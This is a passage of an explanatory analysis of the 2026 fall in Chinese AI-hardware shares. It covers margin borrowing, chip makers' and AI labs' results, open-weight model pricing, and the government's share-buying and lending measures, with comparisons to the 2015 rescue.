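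The average account was still far above the 130% limit. Its ratio fell from 280% on 23 September to 255% on 19 October, and its shares would have had to lose another 49% to reach the limit. Yicai Global's *China’s Margin Trading, Securities Lending Balance Drops Over USD93 Billion* (2026) reported that people in the industry saw no risk of widespread forced selling. But even an account that started at the June average of 296% would have fallen below 130% by late October if its only holding was a stock that had dropped 60%, unless its owner had added money or sold early.

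The best evidence on forced selling comes from China's crash of 2015, when the Shanghai Composite lost about a third of its value in less than four weeks. *Leverage-Induced Fire Sales and Stock Market Crashes* (Bian, He, Shue and colleagues, 2018) used records of individual margin accounts that showed how close each one was to its limit. Investors sold much more as they approached their limits. To rule out bad news about a company as the reason, the researchers compared investors who held the same share on the same day. Shares held largely by accounts near their limits fell unusually far, then recovered over about 40 trading days. That recovery suggests forced selling caused the unusual fall, because a price that falls on bad news about profits has no particular reason to recover.

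In 2015, unregulated lenders let people borrow far more against their own money than brokers did. Bian and colleagues found that accounts financed by these lenders contributed more to the crash than broker-financed accounts did, even though they held fewer shares. Such lenders mattered less in 2026, so the effect was probably weaker, but nobody has published account records that would show how strong it was.

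### Which causes have the best evidence?

The causes are ranked by how good the evidence is that each contributed to the fall, not by how much each contributed.

| Rank | Cause | Did it come first? | Did the most exposed shares fall most? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | High prices | Yes, by months, so they don't explain the date | Broadly: AI hardware fell about three times as far as the Shanghai Composite |
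| 2 | Borrowed money | It peaked three trading days before the STAR 50, but mostly deepened falls already under way | Yes, especially in mid-October |
| 3 | Threat of a US ban | Only for falls from August, or possibly 2 July | Yes, most clearly on 8 October |
| 4 | Doubts about AI demand | Before some of the worst days | Partly: AI shares fell elsewhere in Asia, but much less in America |
| 5 | New shares | Before the falls of 17 July and 24 August | No clear pattern |
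| 6 | Rising bond yields | Before 28 September | No: the Nasdaq soon set a record |
| 7 | The Trump–Xi summit | Before 28 September | No: Hong Kong rose that day |
| 8 | Tax on offshore trusts | After the first month of falls | No: Hong Kong should have suffered most |
| 9 | China's AI export controls | After most of the fall | No: the main targets were AI labs outside the STAR 50 |

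## Were the businesses behind the shares failing?

Most of the listed companies were growing fast. In the first nine months of 2026, the companies in the STAR 50 together earned more than twice as much as in the same months of 2025, and several chip designers whose shares had crashed reported their best quarters ever. The AI labs lost a lot of money, but none of them was in the index. Share prices fell despite rising profits because investors would pay far less than before for each yuan of profit.

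### Chip makers

| First nine months of 2026, in billion yuan | Revenue | Growth in revenue | Net profit | Net profit without one-off items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMIC | 60.6 | 22% | 7.31 | 5.63 |
| Cambricon | 9.53 | 107% | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| Moore Threads | 3.29 | 319% | 0.04 | −0.13 |
| MetaX | 2.82 | 128% | 0.64 | 0.26 |

SMIC's figures come from 文 (2026), *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*; Cambricon's come from its third-quarter filing; Moore Threads' come from 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026); and MetaX's come from 凤凰网's *财报揭秘室｜沐曦股份前三季度扭亏赚6.39亿元，近六成来自金融资产收益* (2026). One-off items include subsidies and investment gains.

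SMIC, which makes chips that other companies design, ran its factories at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter, and its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports co-chief executive Zhao Haijun as saying that demand for AI-related chips had grown faster than the company expected. A full factory is very profitable because much of its cost is fixed. By 凤凰网's calculation in *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026), depreciation made up about 42% of SMIC's cost of sales. Revenue rose 6.1% from the previous quarter while the cost of sales fell slightly, so operating profit rose 33%. Yet SMIC's Shanghai shares lost 13% in September and almost 14% in October.

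Cambricon's accounts are strong too, but the company has bet heavily on future orders. At the end of September it held 11.67 billion yuan of inventory, more than its revenue for the whole nine months, even though accountants value inventory at cost and revenue at selling prices. Customers had paid only 141 million yuan in advance, according to 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026). The stockpile will protect Cambricon from shortages if orders keep growing, but otherwise the company may have to sell old chips cheaply or write them off.

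Cambricon has set a target of at least 100 billion yuan of revenue in total from 2026 to 2028, according to *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026). If the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, this year's revenue will be about 13 billion. Cambricon would then need an average of more than 43 billion a year in 2027 and 2028, over three times as much. In late October, investors were still paying for growth of that kind. Cambricon's shares had fallen 37% from their June high, but the company was worth 586 billion yuan, or about 104 times its annualized third-quarter profit.

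Moore Threads and MetaX are younger and their profits are thinner. Before its listing, Moore Threads told investors it expected its first yearly profit in 2027 at the earliest, so it is ahead of schedule. Its third-quarter revenue was nearly 19 times that of a year earlier, when revenue was only about 83 million yuan. But its operations used 3.3 billion yuan of cash in nine months, mostly to build up inventory and pay suppliers in advance. It had 5.39 billion yuan left, 41% less than at the start of the year, according to 第一财经. At that rate the cash would last a little over a year.

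Nearly 60% of MetaX's nine-month profit came from outside its main business, mostly from gains on financial assets. But its chip business improved greatly. Excluding one-off items, MetaX lost 49 million yuan in the first half of the year and earned 308 million in the third quarter. Its shares fell by more than half while the business was becoming profitable, from 1,033 yuan in July to 450 yuan on 30 October, according to 凤凰网's *暴跌超50%！1800亿GPU巨头，最新财报来了* (2026).

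Some of the weakness in the companies' profits may have been a result of the falling markets rather than a cause. MetaX's financial assets gained 926 million yuan in the first half and lost 383 million in the third quarter. SMIC's operating profit rose from the second quarter to the third, but its net profit fell 10.6%, mainly because its share of the results of partly owned companies went from a gain of $194 million to a loss of $23 million. Some of those companies are investment funds. Neither MetaX nor SMIC listed the holdings, but a portfolio of Chinese technology shares would have gained and then lost value in the same way.

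### Memory makers and other suppliers

CXMT had the largest profits in the industry. It expected to earn more than 130 billion yuan in nine months, about 35 times Cambricon's profit. CXMT makes memory chips, which AI data centres need in huge amounts, and a worldwide shortage had driven up prices. The company is so large that it distorts the totals for the STAR Market. Profits at the 614 companies that had reported by early November rose 475%, or 107% without CXMT, according to *科创板三季报含金量凸显！* (毛, 2026).

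Other suppliers did well too. The optical-chip maker Yuanjie expected its nine-month profit to rise 579% to 660%, and the circuit-board maker Shengyi Electronics expected a rise of 68% to 75%, according to 经济参考报's *112家科创板公司三季报出炉 营收净利双高增印证“科技成色”* (2026). Innolight, the module maker whose shares fell about 60%, earned nearly 11 billion yuan in 2025, roughly double its 2024 profit.

Some of the growth rates mean little. The memory company Biwin's profit rose 28,728%, according to 孙 (2026), in *科创板三季报“含金量足”，614家公司合计扣非净利同比增超674%*, but Biwin had earned almost nothing a year earlier. The boom was also less widespread than the totals suggest. Only 322 of the 614 companies increased their profits. Unitree, whose quarterly profit fell, was among the nearly half that did not.

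### AI labs and cloud companies

The businesses losing money are the labs that develop AI models. In 2025, Zhipu lost about 4.7 billion yuan on revenue of about 720 million. MiniMax lost $1.87 billion on revenue of $79 million, but most of that loss was an accounting effect. Accounting rules treated its early investors' preferred shares as debt. As the company became more valuable, that debt grew on paper, and MiniMax had to record the increase as a loss. Without this and similar items, it lost about $250 million, still about three times its revenue.

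Both labs lose money because they spend much more on research than they earn in revenue. In the first half of 2025 Zhipu spent about 1.6 billion yuan on research, more than eight times its revenue, and most of that spending went on computing. A lab that stops training new models can cut its losses quickly, but its customers may leave for a better model within months.

Moonshot and DeepSeek are private and don't publish accounts, but in March 2025 DeepSeek published an estimate for one day of running its models. Renting the chips would have cost $87,072, and revenue would have been $562,027 if every user had paid the full price of its R1 model. Actual revenue was much lower, because DeepSeek's app is free and its other model was cheaper. The estimate also leaves out research, training and staff. Still, it suggests that running a good model cost only about 15% of R1's list price.

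Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu can afford to invest in AI because they have other businesses. Tencent made a profit of about 225 billion yuan in 2025, mostly from games, advertising and payments, and invested about 79 billion in equipment and buildings. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years. Its cloud revenue grew 36% in the last quarter of 2025, but the group's net profit fell by about two-thirds, partly because it was also spending heavily on a price war in fast deliveries. Baidu lost 11.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025 after a one-off 16.2 billion write-down of older data-centre equipment, which shows how quickly AI hardware can lose its value.

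### How a lab earns money from a model it gives away

A lab that publishes an open-weight model can still sell access to it, but so can anyone else with enough chips. Customers pay by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word.

Suppose a lab spends 100 million yuan training a model that costs 1 yuan per million tokens to run. If the lab charges 3 yuan per million tokens, it keeps 2 yuan and has to sell 50 trillion tokens to recover the 100 million.

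A cloud company now downloads the model. It has the same running cost but no training cost to recover, so it can charge 1.20 yuan and still make a profit. If the lab matches that price, it keeps only 0.20 yuan per million tokens and must sell 500 trillion tokens to recover its training cost, ten times as many as before. Other hosts can push the price even closer to 1 yuan. By then the lab may have to start paying for its next model.

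Zhipu's accounts fit this story well. In the first half of 2025, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was nearly 60% on models it installed on customers' own computers. The margin was slightly negative on models it ran in the cloud, where customers could easily switch to a rival.

Labs that publish their models still have ways to make money from them. They know their own models best and can often run them more cheaply than others do. They can offer a model through their own online service before publishing it, keep their best version private, or charge for help with installation. Publishing a model also brings in users who would otherwise never have heard of the lab. Alibaba is in the easiest position because it also rents out the chips on which people run its published Qwen models, so it can make money even if the models themselves earn nothing.

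Actual prices fell steeply in 2025, but in 2026 they went in both directions:

| Launch | Model | Dollars per million tokens read | Dollars per million tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| July 2025 | Moonshot Kimi K2 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| January 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K2.5 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| February 2026 | Zhipu GLM-5 | 1.00 | 3.20 |
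| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.74 | 3.48 |

These are the developers' list prices at launch, without discounts. DeepSeek cut its price for output tokens by 81% between January and September 2025, to 42 cents. That was not far above 34 cents, a rough guess at R1's running cost based on 15.5% of its old price. V3.2-Exp was cheaper to run than R1, so DeepSeek probably still made some money on it.

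In 2026 the cheapest models got cheaper again, but the labs charged more for their best ones. Zhipu's GLM-5 cost about 45% more per output token than the model it replaced. DeepSeek said that a shortage of advanced computing power limited how many people it could serve with V4-Pro, and that the price would fall once Huawei delivered more of its new machines. In March, Alibaba's and Baidu's cloud businesses announced price rises for AI computing of up to 34% and 30% respectively. Rival hosts can push the price of an open-weight model down to its running cost only if they have spare computing power, so they can't easily undercut the lab when chips are scarce.

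### Will chip makers end up in a price war?

In the Reuters analysis, the Shanghai fund manager Wang Zhuo predicted that all chipmakers and AI suppliers would "eventually end up in a price war". He didn't explain why, but the usual argument is that the chip industry will repeat what happened in solar panels, where too many companies cut prices to keep their factories busy.

Some of the 2026 results fit the start of that story. Cambricon, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame all more than doubled their revenue, and they are trying to replace the same Nvidia products. Cambricon and Moore Threads together held about 15 billion yuan of inventory at the end of September. If demand weakened, both would be under pressure to sell it at the same time. 卜 (2026) calculated in *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈* that Moore Threads' gross margin fell from about 62% to 54% in a year. Price cuts could explain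 this, but so could higher supply costs or a different mix of products and customers.

The best reply is that these companies compete for factory space more than for customers. A new chip designer needs somebody to make its chips, but SMIC's factories were already 97% full, and export controls make it hard to build more advanced ones. More designers would then bid for the same production, which would raise costs but not create a glut. There was no sign of a general price war by October. Cambricon said its gross margin remained high and stable. 金融界 reported that Chinese AI chip makers were raising their prices, although the article was promoting a fund that holds their shares.

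This reply holds only while factory space is scarce. Wang gave no date for his "eventually", so no results from 2026 can prove him wrong. His prediction looks weakest for advanced AI chips and strongest for memory and older types of chip. Memory chips from different makers are close substitutes, and the industry has a long history of shortages leading to overbuilding and then losses. Much of CXMT's 130 billion yuan comes from high prices that its competitors also want to exploit by expanding. In older chips, 金融界 reported that Hua Hong and its partners are investing $4.17 billion in a factory that will process about 55,000 silicon wafers a month.

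The price war had not begun, but investors' expectations of one could still explain part of the crash, because share prices depend on profits many years ahead.

### What Reuters's figures imply about profits

According to 东方财富网's *3个月回撤超两成！科创50指数跌至近半年低位，“估值杀”成主因* (2026), the STAR 50 closed at 1,329.19 on 19 October. That was about 40% below its peak. The price-earnings ratios reported by Reuters fell proportionally more, from nearly 250 to around 100, which implies that trailing profits rose by about half.

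Reuters's rounding makes this imprecise. Profits rose 31% if the ratio actually fell from 240 to 110, and 58% if it fell from 250 to 95.

The dates are a bigger problem. At the end of June, companies' last four reported quarters ran to March. By 27 October only 14 STAR 50 companies had published third-quarter results, according to 每日经济新闻's *186家科创板公司三季报披露 合计营收超4266亿元* (2026), so for most of the index the last four quarters ran to June, and only one of them was new. If companies had earned 1 yuan of profit in each of the old quarters, they would have had to earn 3 yuan in the new one to raise the total from 4 to 6.

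For trailing profits to rise by half, second-quarter profits would have had to roughly triple from a year earlier. SMIC's more than tripled, but Cambricon's rose only 90%. Over the first nine months, profits at STAR 50 companies rose 125.62%, according to 中财网's *科创50超跌筑底 AI芯片需求回暖带动估值修复* (2026). If second-quarter profits grew at that rate, the companies earned 2.26 yuan for every 1 yuan they had earned a year earlier, and trailing profits rose by 31%. Profits rose either way, but a rise of about a third is more plausible than a rise of half.

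The index's membership explains little of this. Moore Threads and MetaX joined in June, before the peak. In September, five companies replaced five others, as 东方财富网's *科创50指数调整样本股 多只半导体芯片股被调入* (2026) reported. One of those removed was the screen maker Everdisplay, which lost about 2.5 billion yuan in 2024. Removing a loss-making company raises the index's total profit even if no other company earns more, so the change may account for part of the gap between a third and a half.

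CXMT had no effect because it joins the STAR 50 only after trading closes on 11 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *科创50指数调整5只样本 长鑫科技、燕东微、华峰测控等新纳入* (2026). Its arrival will immediately make the index look cheaper relative to earnings. If the index trades at 90 times earnings and CXMT enters with a weight of 10% at 20 times earnings, the index's ratio drops to about 67 without any change in share prices or profits.

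The nine-month figure is better evidence than the calculation from ratios because it compares the same companies in both years. It also agrees with a separate count. 毛 reported that profits rose 133% at the STAR 50 companies other than SMIC and Hua Hong, which had not yet published results. Adding SMIC lowers the increase to about 126%. The figure makes the index look slightly better than it is, because companies often join it after a period of fast growth.

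Official data also show profits rising. Profits in high-tech manufacturing rose 50.9% in the first ten months of 2026, and profits at large industrial companies as a whole rose 16%, according to *China's State Council meeting calls for greater role by 'national team'* (Liu, 2026). The match between 50.9% and the "about half" from Reuters's ratios is a coincidence. The official figure covers thousands of companies, including unlisted ones and makers of medicines and aircraft, and it compares ten months with the same ten months of 2025, whereas the Reuters calculation compares two periods that mostly overlap. But the official figure confirms that the profit growth was not limited to a few listed companies.

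### Bad results or lower expectations?

Falling profits explain none of the crash in the STAR 50 as a whole, though they may have mattered for individual companies such as Unitree. If investors had kept paying 250 times earnings, the index would have risen as much as profits did, by between a third and a half. Instead, the price-to-earnings ratio fell by 60%.

Good results can still disappoint investors who expected better ones. In mid-October CXMT forecast a nine-month profit of more than 130 billion yuan, but its quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed. On 19 October the company lost more than 190 billion yuan of market value during trading, according to a 第一财经 headline from that day. Cambricon's quarter-on-quarter profit growth also slowed, but its shares rose 3.84% on the first trading day after its results, as Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom*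 (2026) reported.

Analysts seem to have barely lowered their near-term forecasts. At the peak, the gap between the trailing and forward ratios implied that they expected profits to roughly triple. In late November, 中财网 gave a forecast of 192% profit growth for 2026, which would still nearly triple them. Profits grew 126% in the first nine months, so they would have to grow much faster in the last quarter to reach that forecast. At the end of October, 证券时报's *科技股估值进入相对低位 机构看好二十七股上涨空间* (2026) put the index at about 41 times forecast profits for 2027. Analysts are often slow to cut their forecasts, and many work for brokers who profit when people buy shares, so investors may have stopped believing them.

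Investors may also have changed their minds about the more distant future, and at such high prices a small change can cause a large fall. In a standard textbook formula, the price-earnings ratio is 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*), where *r* is the yearly return that investors demand and *g* is the rate at which they expect profits to grow forever. With a required return of 8% and expected growth of 7.6%, the ratio is 250. If expected growth drops to 7%, the ratio falls to 100. The example is unrealistic because no company can grow at 7% forever, but it shows why shares at 250 times earnings could lose most of their value while the companies reported record profits. A rise in the required return from 8% to 8.6% would have the same effect, so the ratio alone can't show whether investors had become more pessimistic about AI or just less willing to take risks.

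## What did the government do to stop the fall, and did it work?

From October 2026 the government tried to stop the fall mainly by having state-backed investors buy shares through funds. It also made loans for share purchases cheaper and, on 27 November, publicly promised to do more. Prices kept falling while the state-backed investors were buying, but jumped after the promise. The STAR 50 gained about 15% that day, recovering only about a sixth of what it had lost since June.

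The securities regulator had already announced one round of support in July, after the first sharp sell-off, as Wu reported in *Securities watchdog to channel medium- and long-term capital into China markets* (2026). The autumn measures came in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| October onwards | Large sums enter index funds that state-backed investors favour |
| 2 November | The securities regulator proposes looser rules for buybacks that support a share price |
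| 3 November | The central bank helps brokers and fund companies raise cash to buy shares |
| 4 November | The central bank cuts its interest rate on funding for buyback loans from 1.25% to 1% |
| 6 November | The State Council calls for a steadier stock market |
| 22 November | The exchanges announce a cut in the margin requirement from 100% to 80% |
| 27 November | The State Council calls for a bigger role for the "national team" |
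| 30 November | The margin cut takes effect |

### Buying shares through funds

Chinese investors use the name "national team" for the state-backed institutions that buy shares during downturns. Central Huijin, a state-owned investment company, is at its centre. Yicai Global's *China to Give Greater Role to State-Backed Funds to Steady Capital Market* describes two other state companies, China Reform and China Chengtong, as its supporting institutions.

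These investors mostly buy exchange-traded funds, or ETFs, whose units trade on the stock exchange like shares. Suppose an ETF that tracks the CSI 300 holds 1 yuan of shares for each unit. If heavy buying pushes the price of a unit to 1.01 yuan, a dealer can buy 1 yuan of shares in the 300 companies, exchange them with the fund for a new unit, and sell that unit for 1.01 yuan. Dealers repeat this until the gap closes, and their purchases add to demand for the shares.

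Buying index funds lets the state support hundreds of companies without choosing among them, but it is an imprecise way to help AI shares, because money put into a CSI 300 fund also buys banks and liquor makers. Fund figures can also overstate the support. When an investor exchanges shares it already owns for new fund units, the fund grows without any shares being bought on the market.

Signs of state buying appeared in mid-October. Bloomberg reported on 16 October that a CSI 300 fund had received a record inflow, which observers attributed to the state, according to 황 (2026) in *中 증시 구원 등판, CSI300 ETF에 사상 최대 유입*. In one October week, nine funds in which the "national team" of state-backed investors is active took in 128.7 billion yuan, the most since American tariffs hit the market in April 2025, according to 信報's *「國家隊」上周1287億掃入ETF 規模年半最大*.

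Between early October and 27 November, investors put nearly 800 billion yuan more into share ETFs than they took out. Not all of this was state money, because insurers, brokers, private funds and households can buy the same ETFs, and buyers don't have to identify themselves when they buy. The best estimate of the state's share comes from 21 ETFs in which Central Huijin, China Reform, China Chengtong and the social security fund had large holdings in 2025. 凤凰网 reported that these ETFs took in 671.2 billion yuan in October and November, about 82% of the net inflow into all share ETFs in the same data.

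Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the national team bought about $64 billion of ETFs in November, the most since its data began in 2024 (황, 2026, *中 '국가대표팀' 11월 ETF 역대 최대 640억달러 매수*). That is roughly 427 billion yuan, close to the 420 billion that entered the 21 funds by 27 November. Bloomberg may have counted nearly all the money entering funds of this kind as state money, so the two estimates don't necessarily confirm each other.

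The timing also suggests state buying. The 12 of the 21 funds that Central Huijin owned most heavily took in 219 billion yuan on the nine November days when the Shanghai Composite fell. Bargain hunters also buy on such days, but rarely this much.

Yet the 21 funds had a net outflow of 794 billion yuan for the year, so about 1.47 trillion must have left them between January and September, more than twice as much as came back in October and November. If state investors made most of those withdrawals, which would fit the reports that they sold during rallies, they had bought back less than half of what they sold.

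The purchases could lift prices for a day, but they did not stop the slide. On 23 October, shares turned upwards as money flowed into the national team's favourite funds (황, 2026, *中 증시, 국가대표팀 ETF 자금 유입에 상승 전환*). 金融界 reported that broad-index ETFs took in 106.7 billion yuan in the last week of October, but the CSI 300 still fell 2.92%. Between 20 October and 26 November the Shanghai Composite lost 7% and ChiNext lost 20%.

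Prices might have fallen further without the buying, since many people wanted to sell. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reported that mutual funds, brokers, private funds, insurers and the social security fund had all bought more shares than they sold since early October. The net sellers were therefore probably households, foreign investors and the companies' own big shareholders. Margin debt also fell by about 370 billion yuan between the end of September and 19 November, and many borrowers presumably sold shares to repay it.

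AI hardware stocks did get some direct help. ETFs that track the STAR 50 and ChiNext each took in more than 100 billion yuan, according to 每日经济新闻, and took in more as prices fell. If the STAR 50's companies were worth about 8 trillion yuan at the peak, as Reuters's figures imply, they were worth a little over 4 trillion in late November. The money put into the STAR 50 ETFs would then have been only about 2% of the companies' value, spread over almost two months.

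### Buybacks and cheap loans

When a company buys back its own shares, it adds to demand for them. If it then cancels those shares, each remaining share gets a bigger part of the profit. For example, a company with 100 million shares and a profit of 100 million yuan earns 1 yuan per share. If it buys and cancels 5 million shares, it earns about 1.05 yuan per share from the same profit.

Listed companies and their big shareholders bought nearly 60 billion yuan of shares between early October and late November, Xinhua reported. The total was unusually high but less than a tenth of the ETF inflow. The shareholders' purchases don't use the companies' cash or reduce the number of shares.

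Companies spent less on buying shares than they announced. Chen and Chi (2026), in *China’s A-share buybacks hit record high as policy support lifts market confidence*, counted more than 400 buyback plans since 8 October, with a combined ceiling of over 90 billion yuan. More than 50 leading technology companies had announced plans to buy back shares or raise stakes, with a combined ceiling of nearly 30 billion yuan.

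The central bank offered to finance such purchases. It lends to banks at 1%, and the banks lend at a higher rate to companies and their major shareholders. Xinhua's *China's central bank to step up re-lending policy for stock repurchases* (2026) put the banks' applications at more than 200 billion yuan. But banks had paid out just over 280 billion yuan of these loans in the two years since the scheme began, so the applications are a poor guide to how soon the money would reach the market.

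The other scheme lets brokers, fund companies and insurers pledge assets that are hard to sell quickly, such as shares or ETFs, in exchange for safer ones. They can use the safer assets to raise cash for buying shares. Thirty-one firms applied for a total of more than 100 billion yuan, according to *China steps up monetary policy support to bolster stock market* (闫, 2026). The central bank does not buy shares itself under either scheme, and the borrowers bear any losses.

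The regulator's proposed rules put particular pressure on recently listed companies. Xinhua reported that a company could buy back shares to support their price as soon as they fell below the offer price, without waiting until six months after listing. Companies that had raised more than they needed in their offerings would have to set aside part of the surplus for buybacks. A young chip company with such a surplus would be using some of its investors' money to support its own share price.

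### Making it easier to borrow

On Sunday 22 November, the exchanges said they would cut the margin requirement from 100% to 80%, reversing January's increase and letting investors borrow a quarter more against the same collateral. It was the second such cut, after one in August 2023, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Stock Exchanges Cut Margin Requirements Again to Boost Sluggish Market*.

The regulator estimated that the change could theoretically bring in nearly 400 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China announces measures to steady stock market* (2026). Only about 100 billion of that would come from new borrowing, 财联社's *三大交易所同时宣布，时隔十个月融资保证金重回80%，积极信号明确* (2026) reported. Most of the rest depends on investors with existing loans. January's increase applied only to new loans, but the November notice let brokers recalculate existing accounts under the lower requirement, which freed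 collateral for more purchases.

The estimate measures how much investors could borrow, but few wanted to borrow in November. Margin debt had fallen to 2.2 trillion yuan by 19 November, more than 800 billion below its June peak. The 100% requirement had not stopped investors from borrowing record amounts in May and June. The announcement also failed to stop the selling, and the main indexes fell to new lows for the year four days later, on 26 November. The 2023 cut had little lasting effect either, and Chinese shares kept falling for about five months after it.

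On the same Sunday, the exchanges extended several fee cuts, and the Shenzhen exchange published draft rules for market makers on ChiNext. Market makers are firms that continuously offer to buy and sell a share, which makes it easier to trade when there are few other buyers and sellers. But they limit their own losses, so they would not hold up prices for weeks.

### 27 November

The first of the two State Council meetings, on 6 November, had attracted little attention. The official summary was about the economy in general and had only one sentence on the stock market, about improving the mechanisms that keep it steady. It came out on a Friday evening (界面新闻, *国常会*, 2026), when nobody could trade on it.

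Three weeks later, the State Council discussed the stock market as a separate item. It released its summary of the meeting during the market's lunch break, and 每日经济新闻 posted the full text at 12:47, 13 minutes before trading resumed. *China Stocks Surge as State Council Vows Stronger Measures* quotes the economist Tian Lihui, who told Yicai Global that releasing it at noon instead of after the close was a signal meant to change investors' mood while they could still trade.

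According to the readout, the State Council called the stock market vital to the whole economy. It asked the "national team" to do more to steady prices, and Central Huijin to act more like a stabilisation fund, a pool of public money kept for buying shares in a crisis. No State Council readout had used the term "national team" before, according to a Xinhua analysis that Liu cited. English readers may have missed the new term because Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) translated it as "state-backed funds". The readout gave no amount or date for any purchases.

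Xinhua's *China's major stock indexes surge, chip shares rally* (2026) reported closing gains of 14.21% for the STAR Composite, 11.61% for ChiNext and 3.73% for the Shanghai Composite. Yicai Global reported that the STAR 50 gained over 15% but didn't give its closing level. Adding 15% to the previous day's close of about 1,170 gives roughly 1,345.

The STAR 50 was already up 4.43% at midday, so about 30% of its gain came before the readout. Figures published that day on fast-rising industrial profits may have helped, as may a rebound after two very bad days. But the index rose another 10% in the two hours of afternoon trading, and the readout is by far the best explanation for that.

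Investors seem to have been reacting to the promise of state buying, because the buying itself was small. The 21 funds popular with state investors took in 39 billion yuan that day, when total turnover was more than 2 trillion. Of the 39 billion, 93% went into the 12 funds that Central Huijin owned most heavily, which include the biggest CSI 300 funds. Banks have a large weight in the CSI 300, so they should have done well if this money had driven the rally, but they lagged while chip shares led.

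The securities regulator followed up the same afternoon with plans to finish the buyback rules, approve new kinds of index fund, and keep "fake technology" companies from listing, according to 凤凰网. Most of this was already under way or would take months.

### How much of the loss came back?

On Monday 30 November, when the margin cut took effect, ChiNext rose another 4.02% and the Shanghai Composite 1.89%. The rally was fading by Friday 4 December. ChiNext lost 4.48% that day, and the Shenzhen Component closed at 10,701, below its level after the jump a week earlier, as 배 reported in *기술주 팔고 방어주로…촹예반 4.48% 급락, 백주∙은행株만 선방* (2026).

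InfoQuest attributed the fall to the fading effect of the support measures and to caution before two big policy meetings. But Japanese and South Korean shares also fell sharply that day, so Chinese policy was probably only part of the reason. Optical-module makers, which sell mainly abroad, fell most, with Innolight losing 9.12% and Eoptolink 8.24%. Cambricon and SMIC each lost less than 3%.

| Index | 30 June | 26 November | 27 November | 4 December | Part of the loss recovered |
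| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAR 50 | 2,208 | about 1,170 | about 1,345 | – | 17% by 27 November |
| ChiNext | 4,343 | about 2,190 | about 2,440 | about 2,400 | about 10% by 4 December |
| Shanghai Composite | 4,094 | about 3,477 | 3,606 | 3,619 | 23% by 4 December |

The last column divides the points gained since 26 November by the points lost since 30 June. ChiNext's level for 4 December is an estimate that assumes the index moved like the Shenzhen Component between 30 November and 3 December.

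The Shanghai Composite recovered the largest share of its loss because it had fallen the least. The STAR 50's jump on 27 November was its third-largest daily gain ever, but the index was still 39% below its June peak, almost exactly where it had been when Reuters wrote that the bubble had burst. It would have had to rise another 64% to regain that peak.

金融界 presented the growth of share ETFs as a sign of continued state support. The funds were worth 3.1 trillion yuan by 6 December, up more than 200 billion since the meeting. Rising share prices can explain most of that increase. The CSI 300 rose 4.17% on 27 November alone, and a gain of that size adds about 120 billion yuan to funds worth 2.9 trillion. The STAR 50 and ChiNext funds gained far more. The article also put net purchases since early October at nearly 800 billion yuan, the same figure officials had given nine days earlier.

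### The rescue of 2015

China's government intervened much more forcefully in the crash of 2015. In early July it stopped new share offerings and barred anyone who owned more than 5% of a company from selling its shares for six months. China Securities Finance, a state company backed by central bank money, became the main buyer of shares. Police investigated people suspected of "malicious" short selling, and about half of all listed companies suspended trading in their shares. The autumn 2026 measures included no comparable bans.

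The state also spent more in 2015. Goldman Sachs estimated that the national team had bought about 1.5 trillion yuan of shares by the end of August that year, nearly 3% of the value of all tradable shares at the market's peak. The ETF inflow of autumn 2026, which may not all have been state money, was less than 1% of the value of tradable shares at the end of June.

Even so, the 2015 rescue held up the Shanghai Composite for only several weeks. The index closed at 3,507 on 8 July, when the first slide stopped, and rose 18% in the next two weeks. On 27 July it dropped 8.5%, partly because investors feared that the state was withdrawing its support. By 26 August it had fallen to 2,927, about 17% below its 8 July close.

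The economists Yi Huang, Jianjun Miao and Pengfei Wang reached a more favourable conclusion in *Saving China's Stock Market?* (2019). They estimated that the state's purchases increased the value of the rescued companies by far more than they cost, with a net gain in the trillions of yuan. The purchases raised share prices directly by adding to demand, and also made shares easier to trade and companies less likely to default. But any such estimate relies on a guess about how far prices would have fallen otherwise. It also counts gains at market prices, which the state's buying had helped to set.

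### For and against rescues

A rescue is easiest to justify when investors are forced to sell. If brokers must sell an indebted customer's shares at any price, a buyer with plenty of cash can stop one forced sale from causing the next, and may also make a profit. Bian and colleagues found that prices rebounded after the forced selling of 2015, which supports this. Hong Kong's government bought HK$118 billion of shares in August 1998, while speculators were attacking both the currency and the stock market, and later sold most of them to the public at a profit.

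This argument was weaker in 2026, because forced selling was probably less widespread than in 2015. If investors were selling mainly because they thought shares were overpriced, there is no reason to expect a rebound, and the state may have paid too much. In late November ChiNext traded at 25 times trailing earnings, a lower multiple than the Nasdaq's. The STAR 50 still traded at 53 times, even excluding its loss-making companies, so the state could not be sure it had bought those shares cheaply.

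The main argument against rescues is that investors who expect protection will pay too much. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 150 or 50 yuan next year. Its average value is 100 yuan, which is roughly what a sensible investor would pay. If investors believe the state will never let the price fall below 80, the average rises to 115, and they can reasonably pay up to that amount. If the company then disappoints and the state doesn't step in, an investor who paid 115 loses 57%, compared with 50% for one who paid 100.

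Some professionals took state buying into account. In October Morgan Stanley thought Chinese shares could fall another 10% to 15%, but it still preferred A-shares because it saw more signs of national team buying, 信報 reported. That was a reasonable view, but it had nothing to do with company earnings. The finance professor Xi Junyang told Liu that the readout showed that market support was a standing arrangement, not a temporary one. If investors come to believe this, they will have a reason to take more risk in the next boom.

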